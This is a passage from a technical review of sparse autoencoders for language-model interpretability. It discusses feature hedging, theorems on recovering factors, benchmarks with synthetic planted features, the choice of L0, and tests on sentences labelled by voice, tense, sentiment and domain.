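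This theorem holds for any data and any type of autoencoder, but it is weak. The inequality allows equality, so separating the factors may not make reconstruction any less accurate, as Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge. The proof would also work for any other restriction, such as a limit on the number of negative decoder weights, so the theorem provides little information about factors in particular. This matters for the audit of *SAEBench* scores that the same researchers base on it.

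To calculate the cost, they assume that the factor directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and that the encoder and decoder weights of each feature are sums of whole factor directions, each taken zero times or once. They call a dictionary monosemantic if each feature stands for a single factor. For such a dictionary, provided that no feature fires without its factor and no two features share one,

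$$\text{error} + \text{L0} = \text{average number of factors present}$$

Each factor present on a token either activates a feature, which adds 1 to L0, or is left out of the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. A joint feature for two factors is an exception, because it can remove 2 from the squared error while adding only 1 to L0.

A monosemantic dictionary can need a higher L0 than a mixed one to reach the same error. Suppose the best mixed dictionary with an L0 of at most $k$ has error $\epsilon$, and no monosemantic dictionary within that limit does as well. Then a monosemantic dictionary that matches the error must have an L0 above $k$, and at least the average number of factors present minus $\epsilon$. The theorem assumes that a matching monosemantic dictionary exists, which may require more features.

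### Three factors and two features

In the smallest interesting case, there are three factors, $i$, $j$ and $k$, but only two features, both of which may be active at once. Mencattini and colleagues derive general inequalities for this case. The probabilities below are one example, with reconstruction errors for two dictionaries. The first has a feature for $j$ and a feature for $k$. The second replaces the feature for $j$ with a joint feature for $i$ and $j$, which fires only when both factors are present.

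| Factors present | Probability | Error with $j$ and $k$ | Error with $i+j$ and $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| $i$ | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| $j$ | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| $k$ | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| $i, j$ | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| $i, k$ | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| $j, k$ | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| $i, j, k$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.40** | **0.30** |

No other pair of single-factor features has an error below 0.40. Features for $i$ and $k$ also give 0.40, and features for $i$ and $j$ give 0.45. The joint feature also makes the code sparser, with an L0 of 0.70 instead of 0.85. An average of 1.25 factors are present, so a monosemantic dictionary would need an L0 of at least 1.25 − 0.30 = 0.95 to match the lower error. It would also need a third feature.

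The joint feature has the lower error whenever

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed factors are present. This is equivalent to saying that $i$ is present in more than half of the cases in which $j$ is present. Here the share is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. If only one feature may be active at a time, the condition weakens to $p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j$, and the advantage of the joint feature grows from 0.10 to 0.15.

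Mencattini and colleagues also argue that feature splitting can arise in such narrow dictionaries, with a joint feature for factors $i$ and $j$ plus a separate feature for one of them. This is possible when only one feature may be active. When both may be active, simple features for $i$ and $j$ reconstruct everything the split pair does, and more, so splitting never has the lowest error.

The example does not depend on the zero-one assumption. If the joint feature can fire at half strength when only one of its factors is present, its error falls from 0.30 to 0.15, although L0 rises to 1.00. A decoder bias, which adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, would lower the monosemantic dictionary's error from 0.40 to 0.24 by supplying an average amount of $i$, but this is still worse than 0.15.

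Not all of the scores from the previous section would distinguish the two dictionaries. With the original zero-one features, the best predictor of $i$ is right 70% of the time from the monosemantic code and 85% of the time from the mixed one. For $j$ the figures are 100% and 85%, and for $k$ both are 100%. Average informativeness is therefore 0.90 for both dictionaries, even though only the monosemantic one has a perfect feature for $j$.

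The two dictionaries explain only 45% and 59% of the variance, which is poor by the usual standard. But suppose that the activations also contain 100 independent factors as common as $i$, and that both dictionaries have a perfect feature for each. The dictionary without the joint feature then explains 98.4% of the variance, and the one with it explains 98.8%. A very accurate reconstruction can thus include a mixed feature, and removing the mixture would make the reconstruction slightly worse.

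### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, had already found this kind of mixing in trained autoencoders. In feature hedging, the dictionary is too small to give each factor its own feature, and a feature includes part of a related factor. Unlike the joint features above, a hedged feature can contain a small or even negative share of the second factor.

Their simplest experiments used an autoencoder with one feature and two factors in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Factor 1 was present in a quarter of the samples. They varied only how often factor 2 accompanied it:

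| Relationship | Factor 2 present, given factor 1 | Factor 2 present, without factor 1 | Factor 2 in the trained feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Factor 2 requires factor 1 | 0.2 | 0 | positive, about a quarter as much as factor 1 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | positive, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | negative |

The reconstruction error causes the mixing. Squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones, so reconstructing both factors imperfectly gives a lower error than ignoring one of them. A stronger L1 penalty helped only with positively correlated factors, where mixing makes the feature fire more often. When the dictionary was large enough for both factors, the autoencoder learned them correctly, whether their correlation was positive or negative.

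Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to correlation. Mencattini and colleagues disagree and argue that joint occurrence matters, because their inequalities contain raw probabilities. They say they have a counterexample in which mixing occurs at zero correlation and does not occur at strong correlation, but the appendix section they cite does not contain it.

Mixing can occur without correlation, but this is unusual. In the three-factor model, a joint feature is favoured only if $i$ is present in more than half of the cases with $j$. If $i$ is present on fewer than half of all tokens, this implies a positive correlation, so mixing at zero correlation requires a factor that is hardly sparse. Correlation without mixing is easy to construct. If $i$ has probability 0.05, $j$ has probability 0.10 and both occur together with probability 0.04, their correlation is 0.54, but $i$ accompanies $j$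 only 40% of the time, so a joint feature is not favoured.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the bias, which Mencattini and colleagues set to zero. Suppose that a feature fires at strength 1 exactly when factor 1 is present. The bias that minimises the error is the average activation vector without factor 1, and the best decoder direction is the difference between the averages with and without it:

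$$d = g_1 + \bigl[\Pr(2 \mid 1) - \Pr(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\bigr]\, g_2$$

The share of factor 2 is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the four experiments, matching the signs of the results with a weak L1 penalty. Without a decoder bias, the subtracted term disappears and the shares are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The feature would then contain some of factor 2 even when the factors are independent or negatively correlated. Since sparse autoencoders normally have a decoder bias, correlation predicts this kind of error better than joint occurrence does. Joint occurrence still matters for sparsity, because a feature for a pair reduces the number of active features by one whenever the pair occurs, whether or not the factors are correlated.

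Hedging is harder to measure in a language model because the factors are unknown. Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on 250 million tokens, added 64 features to a copy of each, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old feature had absorbed part of a factor that now has its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should lose that part. The hedging degree is the average change in the old decoder directions along the new ones, minus the change along 64 random directions.

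In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was much higher for dictionaries of up to 4,096 features than for larger ones, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536. The layer and L0 affected it less. In a case study, a newly added feature responded to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

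However, the baseline may be too lenient. Learned features tend to lie in directions along which the activations vary a lot, so any change in the old features could overlap more with the new features than with random directions. A small positive hedging degree is therefore weak evidence of hedging, although this overlap does not obviously explain why the degree rises steeply in small dictionaries.

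Larger dictionaries reduce hedging but make feature absorption worse. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but make hedging worse, because their inner dictionaries are small. Chanin and colleagues weighted each level's loss at about 0.75 times that of the next larger level. This improved k-sparse probing compared with both standard Matryoshka and ordinary autoencoders, but it did not eliminate hedging or absorption.

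### Conditions for recovering the factors

Even a dictionary with enough features can misrepresent the factors. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three factors in two dimensions. The first factor has an axis to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two factors nearly cancel. An autoencoder that has learned the correct direction for each factor produces the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This reconstructs the vector perfectly, but the strongest factor now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

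Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes complete as the probability of each factor approaches zero. Their proof requires that the factors are independent and equally distributed, that no two directions have a positive dot product, and that there are at least as many features as factors. In this limit, almost every token that contains a factor contains only one, so factors cannot cancel each other. The solution is also unique if there are exactly as many features as factors. The analysis leaves out the bias and the L1 penalty.

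Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several factors per token and do not require independence. They prove that the factor directions are nearly unique, apart from splitting, under these conditions:

- Each token contains at most a small, fixed number of factors.
- A factor is reasonably strong, on average, when it is present.
- The factor directions are nearly perpendicular.
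- For any two factors, the share of one factor's tokens that also contain the other is far below $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of factors.

The last condition is strict. With 10,000 factors, the share of one factor's tokens on which any other given factor is also present must be well below 1%. With a million factors, the limit is 0.1%. In the three-factor model, a joint feature becomes worthwhile when this same conditional probability exceeds one half. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, recovery fell sharply as the share approached $1/\sqrt{K}$.

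Uniqueness holds only among decompositions that meet the conditions, so a decomposition whose features often occur together could still fit the same data. The guarantee that training finds the factors assumes random Gaussian directions. It applies to a simplified version of a special algorithm that adjusts each feature's bias to control how often the feature fires, not to the usual L1 or TopK training.

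In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that any dictionary must satisfy to be optimal under the L1 penalty, whatever process generated the data. Independent sparse factors meet these conditions regardless of the angle between their directions. Correlated factors can also meet them if each one takes its full range of values while the other is absent.

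Optimal features do not form a hierarchy in which one feature fires only while another is active. Suppose that one feature represents text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, and another represents digits in such text. On a digit, both features fire at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction at a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. Training therefore leads to separate features for digits and for other base64 text, even if the model represents base64 as one factor.

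Adding features doesn't solve this problem. Dorrell shows that as the dictionary grows, it divides the data into finer and finer groups, until every direction that occurs in the data has its own feature. A large dictionary can therefore avoid hedging and still have no single feature for a general factor.

### Training on differences between inputs

Another approach is to change the training data. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the differences between the activation vectors of pairs of texts. Factors with the same value in both texts cancel, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct only what changed. The researcher does not need to know which factors changed in each pair.

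The theory assumes that activations are a linear function of the factors. It also requires that

- the directions of all the factors that ever change are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than coordinates in the activation vector;
- the observed changes, taken together, cover every combination of these factors;
- for any two of these factors, some pairs change one but not the other;
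- the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

If the autoencoder has one feature per changing factor, perfect reconstruction recovers the changes up to an invertible linear mixture. Perfect informativeness and explicitness would establish the same kind of identification. Limiting L0 to the true average number of changes then rules out every mixture except reordering and rescaling, because any other would have more nonzero entries on average. Each feature must therefore match one factor.

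These assumptions allow factors to be correlated. For example, texts about science may usually be positive, as long as some pairs change the sentiment but not the domain, and others change the domain but not the sentiment. In a test with two correlated factors on Gemma-2-2B, the MCC was 0.90 for the sparse shift autoencoder and 0.58 for a sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on ordinary activations. On prompts about refusal, the scores were almost equal (0.62 and 0.61).

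The theorem's assumptions are harder to meet with ordinary text. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest pairing any two prompts from a dataset, but two unrelated texts can differ in almost everything. The number of changing factors could then exceed the number of coordinates, in which case the theorem would not apply. Tense also violates the continuity assumption if it only switches between present and past. In practice, the method replaces the L0 limit with an L1 limit and uses more features than the theory allows. The theorem's guarantee is therefore most relevant to pairs designed so that only a limited set of factors can change.

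### What would have to hold in a language model

The arguments for mixing rest on three fairly modest assumptions. The language model's activations are roughly sums of factor directions, some factors are correlated or often occur together, and the dictionary is too small or its L0 too low to represent all the factors separately. Hewitt's results with steering vectors cast some doubt on the first assumption, but the other two are very plausible. Chanin and colleagues point out that even very large dictionaries seem to miss factors.

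The exact formulas of Mencattini and colleagues assume that the factors have perpendicular directions, so they do not cover superposition, the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. Their simulation with 20 factors in six dimensions nevertheless showed the same trade-off. The trade-off probably carries over to language models, but its size does not.

The recovery theorems require much more, and language probably violates their conditions. Almost every passage about a court judgment is also legal text, so the two factors occur together in close to 100% of those passages, while the theorems require a share far below 1%. Even the grammar of Mueller and colleagues violates this condition. Its tense and voice factors are independent, but every sentence has both, so if half of the sentences are active, about half of the past-tense sentences are active too. The theorems therefore offer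 no assurance for these tests, although recovery may still succeed because their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

All of these results also concern optimal solutions, which training may not reach. Dorrell found that real autoencoders satisfy the optimality conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them on data less similar to it. Meeting these conditions shows at most that small changes would not improve the dictionary, so a very different dictionary could still have a lower loss.

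Another way to check is to compare training runs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained autoencoders with 4,096 features, 40 of them active, on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. They changed only the random seed between runs, then matched the features of each pair of runs by decoder direction. For TopK, the matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active features was only 0.40, where 1 means that the same features fire. A version with a more powerful encoder reduced the error from 0.166 to 0.148 but did not increase the overlap, which was 0.38.

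Nelson and colleagues also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features, so the decoder directions alone do not always determine the code. They give conditions under which two runs must nearly agree, including low error, features that are distinct enough when active together, and enough variety in which features occur together.

Even if different runs learned the same features, those features might not match the factors. In the three-factor example, every run that minimises the error would learn the same joint feature for $i$ and $j$. Disagreement is more informative, because two different dictionaries cannot both match the same list of factors one to one.

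*MetaSAEs* (2026) provides some direct evidence of a trade-off in a real model. It describes a penalty on features that a second autoencoder can break down into others. On GPT-2 large, with L0 fixed at 64, the penalty reduced how often related features fired together and improved automated interpretability scores, but it raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. This fits the theory. However, neither improvement was measured against known factors, so it is unclear whether the new features track single factors any better.

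## Experiments on synthetic activations with planted features

Researchers can use synthetic activations to check whether training recovers the factors in practice. They train the autoencoder only on sums of planted factor directions, then compare its decoder with those directions.

The usual measure is the cosine between a factor's direction $g_j$ and the closest decoder direction $d_i$:

$$r_j = \max_i\, \cos(d_i, g_j)$$

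The highest cosine similarity between a planted factor and any learned feature is 1 if some feature points exactly along the factor. A feature that mixes two perpendicular factors equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Some studies average these highest cosines over the factors, and others count the factors whose highest cosine is above a threshold.

### 3,200 independent factors

Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic data from 3,200 factors, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each sample. They gave their autoencoders 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match. The factors were independent, so the autoencoders had no correlations between them to use. The researchers counted a factor as recovered if its highest cosine similarity with any autoencoder feature was above 0.8. Chance matches are unlikely to reach this threshold, because the closest of 3,200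 random directions to a given factor typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35.

In the first version of the data, each factor was present in one out of every 160 samples. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the factors. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a recovery rate of 0.03% for Matryoshka, or one factor. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the factors.

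The second version gave the factors long-tailed frequencies. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the factors and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more medium-frequency factors but missed some of the most common.

These percentages give every factor equal weight, whether it appears in 6% of samples or three in a million. Given the distribution of frequencies, the most common 8% of factors account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. If TopK found mainly the most common factors, it missed little that affects reconstruction. The other three missed a lot that affects it. Rarity cannot explain their failure in the first version, where all factors were equally common.

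An autoencoder can explain 67% of the variance without finding the factors because 3,200 directions easily cover 100 dimensions. Suppose that the dictionary is random and a greedy search picks the direction closest to the vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on the remainder. When the closest direction has a cosine of 0.35 with what remains, each step removes about 12% of the remaining squared length, so 20 steps remove roughly 90%. An ordinary encoder chooses all its features at once and does worse than this search, but the calculation shows that a sparse and fairly accurate reconstruction does not require the factors' directions.

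### Hierarchy, correlation and unequal frequencies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard set of synthetic data in which factors can depend on one another, as they do in language. It has 16,384 nearly perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 factors present. The program generates each sample in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for each factor, with weak correlations between the numbers, and switches the factor on if the number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make a few factors common and most of them rare.
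2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the factors, which form 128 trees. A factor stays on only if its parent is on, and at most one child of any parent stays on.
3. It draws a strength for each remaining factor. A child tends to be stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. It adds up the scaled directions and a constant vector.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 features at L0 values from 15 to 45. They used the version of MCC that compares directions, pairing features and factors one to one. They measured firing separately with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a feature's firings in which its factor is present) and recall (the share of the factor's occurrences in which the feature fires).

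Matching pursuit, which replaces the usual encoder with the greedy search described above, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but its reconstruction was poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close to each other on all three measures. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders of five architectures on the same data. Shi and colleagues report that the MCC of these autoencoders ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

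To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the factor directions overlap more, which lowered the explained variance of every architecture except matching pursuit. Matching pursuit's explained variance rose, but its MCC and F1 fell. Because of the overlaps, its greedy search could evidently fit the vectors more closely by using features that did not belong to the factors present.

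Other changes to the data also raised some scores and lowered others. Stronger correlations between factors raised explained variance for most architectures and slightly lowered F1. More variable strengths raised MCC and lowered F1 for every architecture. A wide range of strengths seems to make the directions easier to learn but weak occurrences harder to tell from interference. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

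Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common factors, reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the vectors contained enough information to detect these factors. This rules out the explanation that interference had made them undetectable. The comparison with autoencoders favours the probes, because an autoencoder has no labels and must share its features among all the factors.

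Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on this data, using the settings from their own experiment. They measured recovery as the average best cosine, without one-to-one pairing:

| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 20 | Average best cosine, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 100 | Average best cosine, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
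| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

In these experiments, better reconstruction mostly accompanies better recovery of the planted features. At an L0 of 20, ranking the architectures by reconstruction gives the same order as ranking them by recovery. The level of explained variance is still a poor guide to recovery, since values of about 0.89 occur with cosines from 0.49 to 0.64.

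Matryoshka ranks last in this table but first in the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, probably partly because they modified the part of its loss that revives inactive features. This change improved recovery, especially at low L0. The two studies also measure recovery differently. Neither ranking should be treated as a fixed property of the architectures.

### The wrong L0 produces the wrong features

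With synthetic data, a researcher can set L0 to the true number of factors present, but for a language model this number is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied what happens when L0 is too low or too high.

Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular factors, each present in 40% of samples, for an average of two per sample. Factor 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five features and an L0 of 2 learned all five factors. The researchers then started another autoencoder at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Each of its features for the other four factors acquired a part of factor 0. This part was negative when the correlation was −0.4, and the features did not mix factors when there was no correlation.

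Negative mixing could be common in language models because most pairs of specific topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a negative component of a feature for Harry Potter.

A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular factors with random correlations, of which 11 were present on average:

| L0 of the autoencoder | Result |
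|---|---|
| 5 | every feature is a mixture |
| 11 | every factor has its own feature |
| 18 | many features are correct, others are mixtures |

For comparison, the researchers built an autoencoder from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with mixed features. A researcher comparing the two on reconstruction at equal sparsity, as most papers do, would reject the correct dictionary. Theory predicts this incentive to mix factors, and it appeared here in a trained autoencoder whose dictionary had enough features for every factor.

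Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that persist after L0 is raised. Many features were still wrong after L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11, but the autoencoder learned the correct factors when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11.

Bal shows that a high L0 can prevent an autoencoder from recovering known factors. A small network learned to compress 32 factors into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 features on the compressed vectors and counted a factor as recovered when its cosine similarity with a feature reached 0.9. A TopK autoencoder with four active features recovered all 22 factors. With 13 active features, the squared error was 34 times smaller, but the autoencoder recovered only 11% of the factors. Each factor was present in 5% of samples, so a sample contained about one of the 22 on average, and the extra active features had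 no factors left to represent. More active features almost always reduce the error, so reconstruction error can't be used to detect an L0 that is too high.

Since the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the decoder. Features that contain parts of the same factors point in similar directions, so mixing factors should raise the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. In the experiment with 50 factors, this average was lowest at the true L0. For autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The accuracy of k-sparse probes peaked near the same L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

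The agreement with the probes makes this conclusion plausible, although probes measure how well features detect labelled attributes, not whether the directions are correct. The method is also better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. For Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to have become purer while others had become more mixed.

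A correct L0 does not guarantee recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 features for the 50 factors, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common factors present at once. Even at that L0, there was some feature hedging. Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK autoencoder had both the right L0 and the right dictionary size, but it recovered only 3 of 3,200 factors. The most obvious difference from the successful case is crowding. Korznikov and colleagues fit 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, whereas the successful experiment had only 50 directions, all perpendicular, in the same number of dimensions.

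### Random directions and real models

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 factors per dimension because sparse autoencoders for language models often have 32 features per dimension. But the overlap between random directions depends much more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a direction and its nearest neighbour have an absolute cosine of about 0.35. At the same ratio in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the cosine would be about 0.09.

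The number of factors present at once also matters, because each one adds interference. If all strengths are about 1, the typical size of the total interference is the square root of the ratio of factors present to dimensions, which is 0.45 for Korznikov and colleagues and 0.21 for SynthSAEBench. The experiment with 3,200 factors is easier than a language model in some ways, since its factors are independent and its L0 is correct, but it is probably harder in terms of interference.

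Two other studies suggest that recovery depends on how many factors are present in each sample. Chen and colleagues used the same ratio of 32, with 4,096 factors in 128 dimensions, but added only three factors per sample. Their special training algorithm recovered nearly all 4,096. In synthetic tests, Cui and colleagues found that autoencoders generally failed to recover all the factors unless these were extremely sparse. The near-zero recovery rates of Korznikov and colleagues may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a language model, though they prove that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the factors.

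The feature directions in SynthSAEBench are less crowded. The absolute cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to the overlap of a billion factors in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of factors, or how strong the correlations and hierarchy should be. The directions are also random, whereas a trained model may place related factors in related directions. Bal's planted factors avoid this problem because a network learned their directions, but that network had only eight dimensions.

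Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat success on synthetic data as a minimum requirement for an autoencoder. That is fair only if the synthetic data are no harder than a language model's activations in other respects. This assumption is doubtful for the most crowded experiment and more reasonable for SynthSAEBench.

### Dictionary size and the definition of recovery

A dictionary of 4,096 features cannot represent 16,384 factors separately, but it can still get a perfect score on SynthSAEBench, because MCC averages only over matched pairs and F1 only over features. Chanin constructed a dictionary from the first 4,096 true directions, with exact activations, and it scored 1 on both. Training is unlikely to reach this solution, because feature hedging gives a lower error. Low scores on SynthSAEBench therefore reflect the small dictionary as well as any other failure of training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso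 consider the small dictionary realistic, because dictionaries for language models are probably too small as well. The experiment with 3,200 features for 3,200 factors shows that recovery can fail even when the dictionary has enough features.

Researchers choose the cosine similarity above which a factor counts as recovered. At a threshold of 0.8, up to 36% of a decoder direction's squared length can come from something other than the factor, and at 0.9 the limit is 19%. A threshold of 0.7 would count an equal mixture of two perpendicular factors as a recovery of both. Averages need no threshold but do not show the distribution. An MCC of 0.79 could mean that every feature is slightly wrong, or that most are perfect and some are useless. Percentages from studies with different data and matching rules do not estimate a common recovery rate.

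No threshold on the cosine can show whether a feature fires correctly. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common, so a feature could match two factors that pointed in opposite directions, even though it would fire for only one of them. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 matched features never fired when their factor was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one.

### What the TopK exception shows

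TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted directions, so the vectors contained enough information to identify them, and ordinary training could find them. The other three architectures had the same data, dictionary size and average L0, so their failure was not inevitable and does not show that sparse autoencoders in general are unable to recover planted factors.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit of 20 active features per sample, which leaves less room for alternative representations. This may be right, but the limit does not match the data especially well, since the number of factors present varies and is exactly 20 in only about 9% of samples. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary too, yet it found only three factors. TopK's advantage probably comes from how the limit guides training rather than from describing the data better.

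In such a crowded space, the TopK autoencoder could also have a nearly perfect decoder and still detect poorly which factors are present. Suppose that each encoder direction equals the true factor direction and the 20 features with the largest readings fire. With interference of about 0.45 and more than 3,000 absent factors, many absent factors would have larger readings than present ones. By a rough calculation, only about a third of the active features would belong to a factor in the sample.

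TopK kept its lead with long-tailed frequencies and on SynthSAEBench, so its advantage is not limited to equally common, independent factors. On Gemma-2-2B, however, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders with partly random, frozen weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. They conclude that the synthetic advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. The evidence does not establish this, because none of the scores on Gemma-2-2B measures the recovery of true directions. These tests therefore could not detect whether TopK recovers more of a language model's factors than the other architectures do.

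## Experiments on text labelled with known factors

Tests on synthetic activations don't use a language model. In the studies below, a trained language model processes text with known factors. Nobody knows the true directions in such a model, so researchers can only check whether features detect the factors and whether changing a feature changes the matching factor.

### Four factors in generated sentences

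Mueller and colleagues used their grammar to generate sentences that differ in voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. By default the factors vary independently. To create a correlation, the researchers made positive sentiment more common in science sentences and trained separate autoencoders at correlations from 0 to 1. They always tested on sentences with independent factors, so an autoencoder that had merged science with positive sentiment would score lower.

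The researchers trained ReLU, TopK and SpADE autoencoders on a middle layer of each of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. SpADE activates a feature according to the distance between the activation vector and a learned point. They also trained sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of sentences, on the final layer. For comparison, they scored an autoencoder with random weights, single coordinates of the residual stream, public autoencoders trained on natural text, and probes trained with the labels.

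Probes had by far the highest mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Sparse shift autoencoders generally did best among the methods without labels. TopK also did well, except on positive sentiment, and the public autoencoders roughly matched the best of those trained on generated sentences. The paper presents these scores as plots, but it lists reconstruction accuracy for each autoencoder. These are the values for training data without correlations:

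| Autoencoder | Explained variance, Pythia-70M | Inactive features, Pythia-70M | Explained variance, Gemma-2-2B | Inactive features, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 99.6% | 58.7% | 98.7% | 49.6% |
| SpADE | 99.7% | 58.8% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| TopK | 94.2% | 97.6% | 78.1% | 99.4% |
| Public, natural text | 99.5% | 99.8% | 93.6% | 99.6% |

Explained variance predicted MCC poorly. TopK explained the least variance on both models, but its features matched the factors comparatively well. On Gemma-2-2B, the public autoencoder explained much more variance than TopK and activated a smaller share of its features, but had no clear overall advantage in MCC.

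Probes and SpADE kept a fairly constant MCC until the correlation between the two factors in the training data reached 0.5, and then got worse. Sparse shift autoencoders did not get worse until the correlation reached 1, when the data no longer distinguish the factors. Repeating the experiment with past tense and passive voice as the correlated pair gave similar results. The main difference was that the public autoencoders detected the past tense far better than those trained on sentences generated from the test grammar, especially on Gemma-2-2B, so training on that grammar is not always an advantage.

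### High disentanglement and low completeness

Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of autoencoder, but completeness was low. Most features helped to predict only one of the four listed factors, but the autoencoders spread each factor over many features instead of giving it a single one.

Low completeness also helps explain why MCC was far below 1. Most of the k-sparse probes stopped improving at about ten features, and if a factor were split evenly among ten features, each feature's correlation with it could be at most 0.23. At the same $k$, probes on TopK and sparse shift features did better than probes on residual stream coordinates, so these autoencoders concentrated the factors to some extent. ReLU features had no such advantage.

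The values of C suggest that factors are spread over more than ten features. The 128 active features of the TopK autoencoder for Pythia-70M make up 2.4% of its dictionary, so the dictionary has about 5,300 features. At that size, a factor that depends equally on ten features has a C of 0.73, and C falls to 0.5 only when the factor depends equally on 73. This is compatible with the k-sparse probing result, because a k-sparse probe can use only a few features, whereas the predictors used to compute C can use all of them.

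Mueller and colleagues take the high I and E as a sign that the autoencoders identify the factors up to an invertible linear mixture. These scores are weak evidence of success, because linear probes on the original activations were already almost perfectly accurate. Any code that preserves the activations well should therefore score high on both.

### How the short list raises D

D covers only the listed factors, as the earlier example of legal text showed. With only voice, tense, sentiment and domain on the list, D can detect few of the ways a feature might mix factors.

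The size of the dictionary adds to this. If the predictor for each factor relied on ten features chosen at random from 5,300, the expected number of shared features across all pairs of the four predictors would be about 0.1. D would then almost always be 1, even if no feature were specific to a factor. Real predictors do not use random features, but when a dictionary has many redundant features, different predictors can similarly rely on different ones. This is consistent with the tests on hand-built codes by Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, in which D rose with the number of codes even though every code was a mixture.

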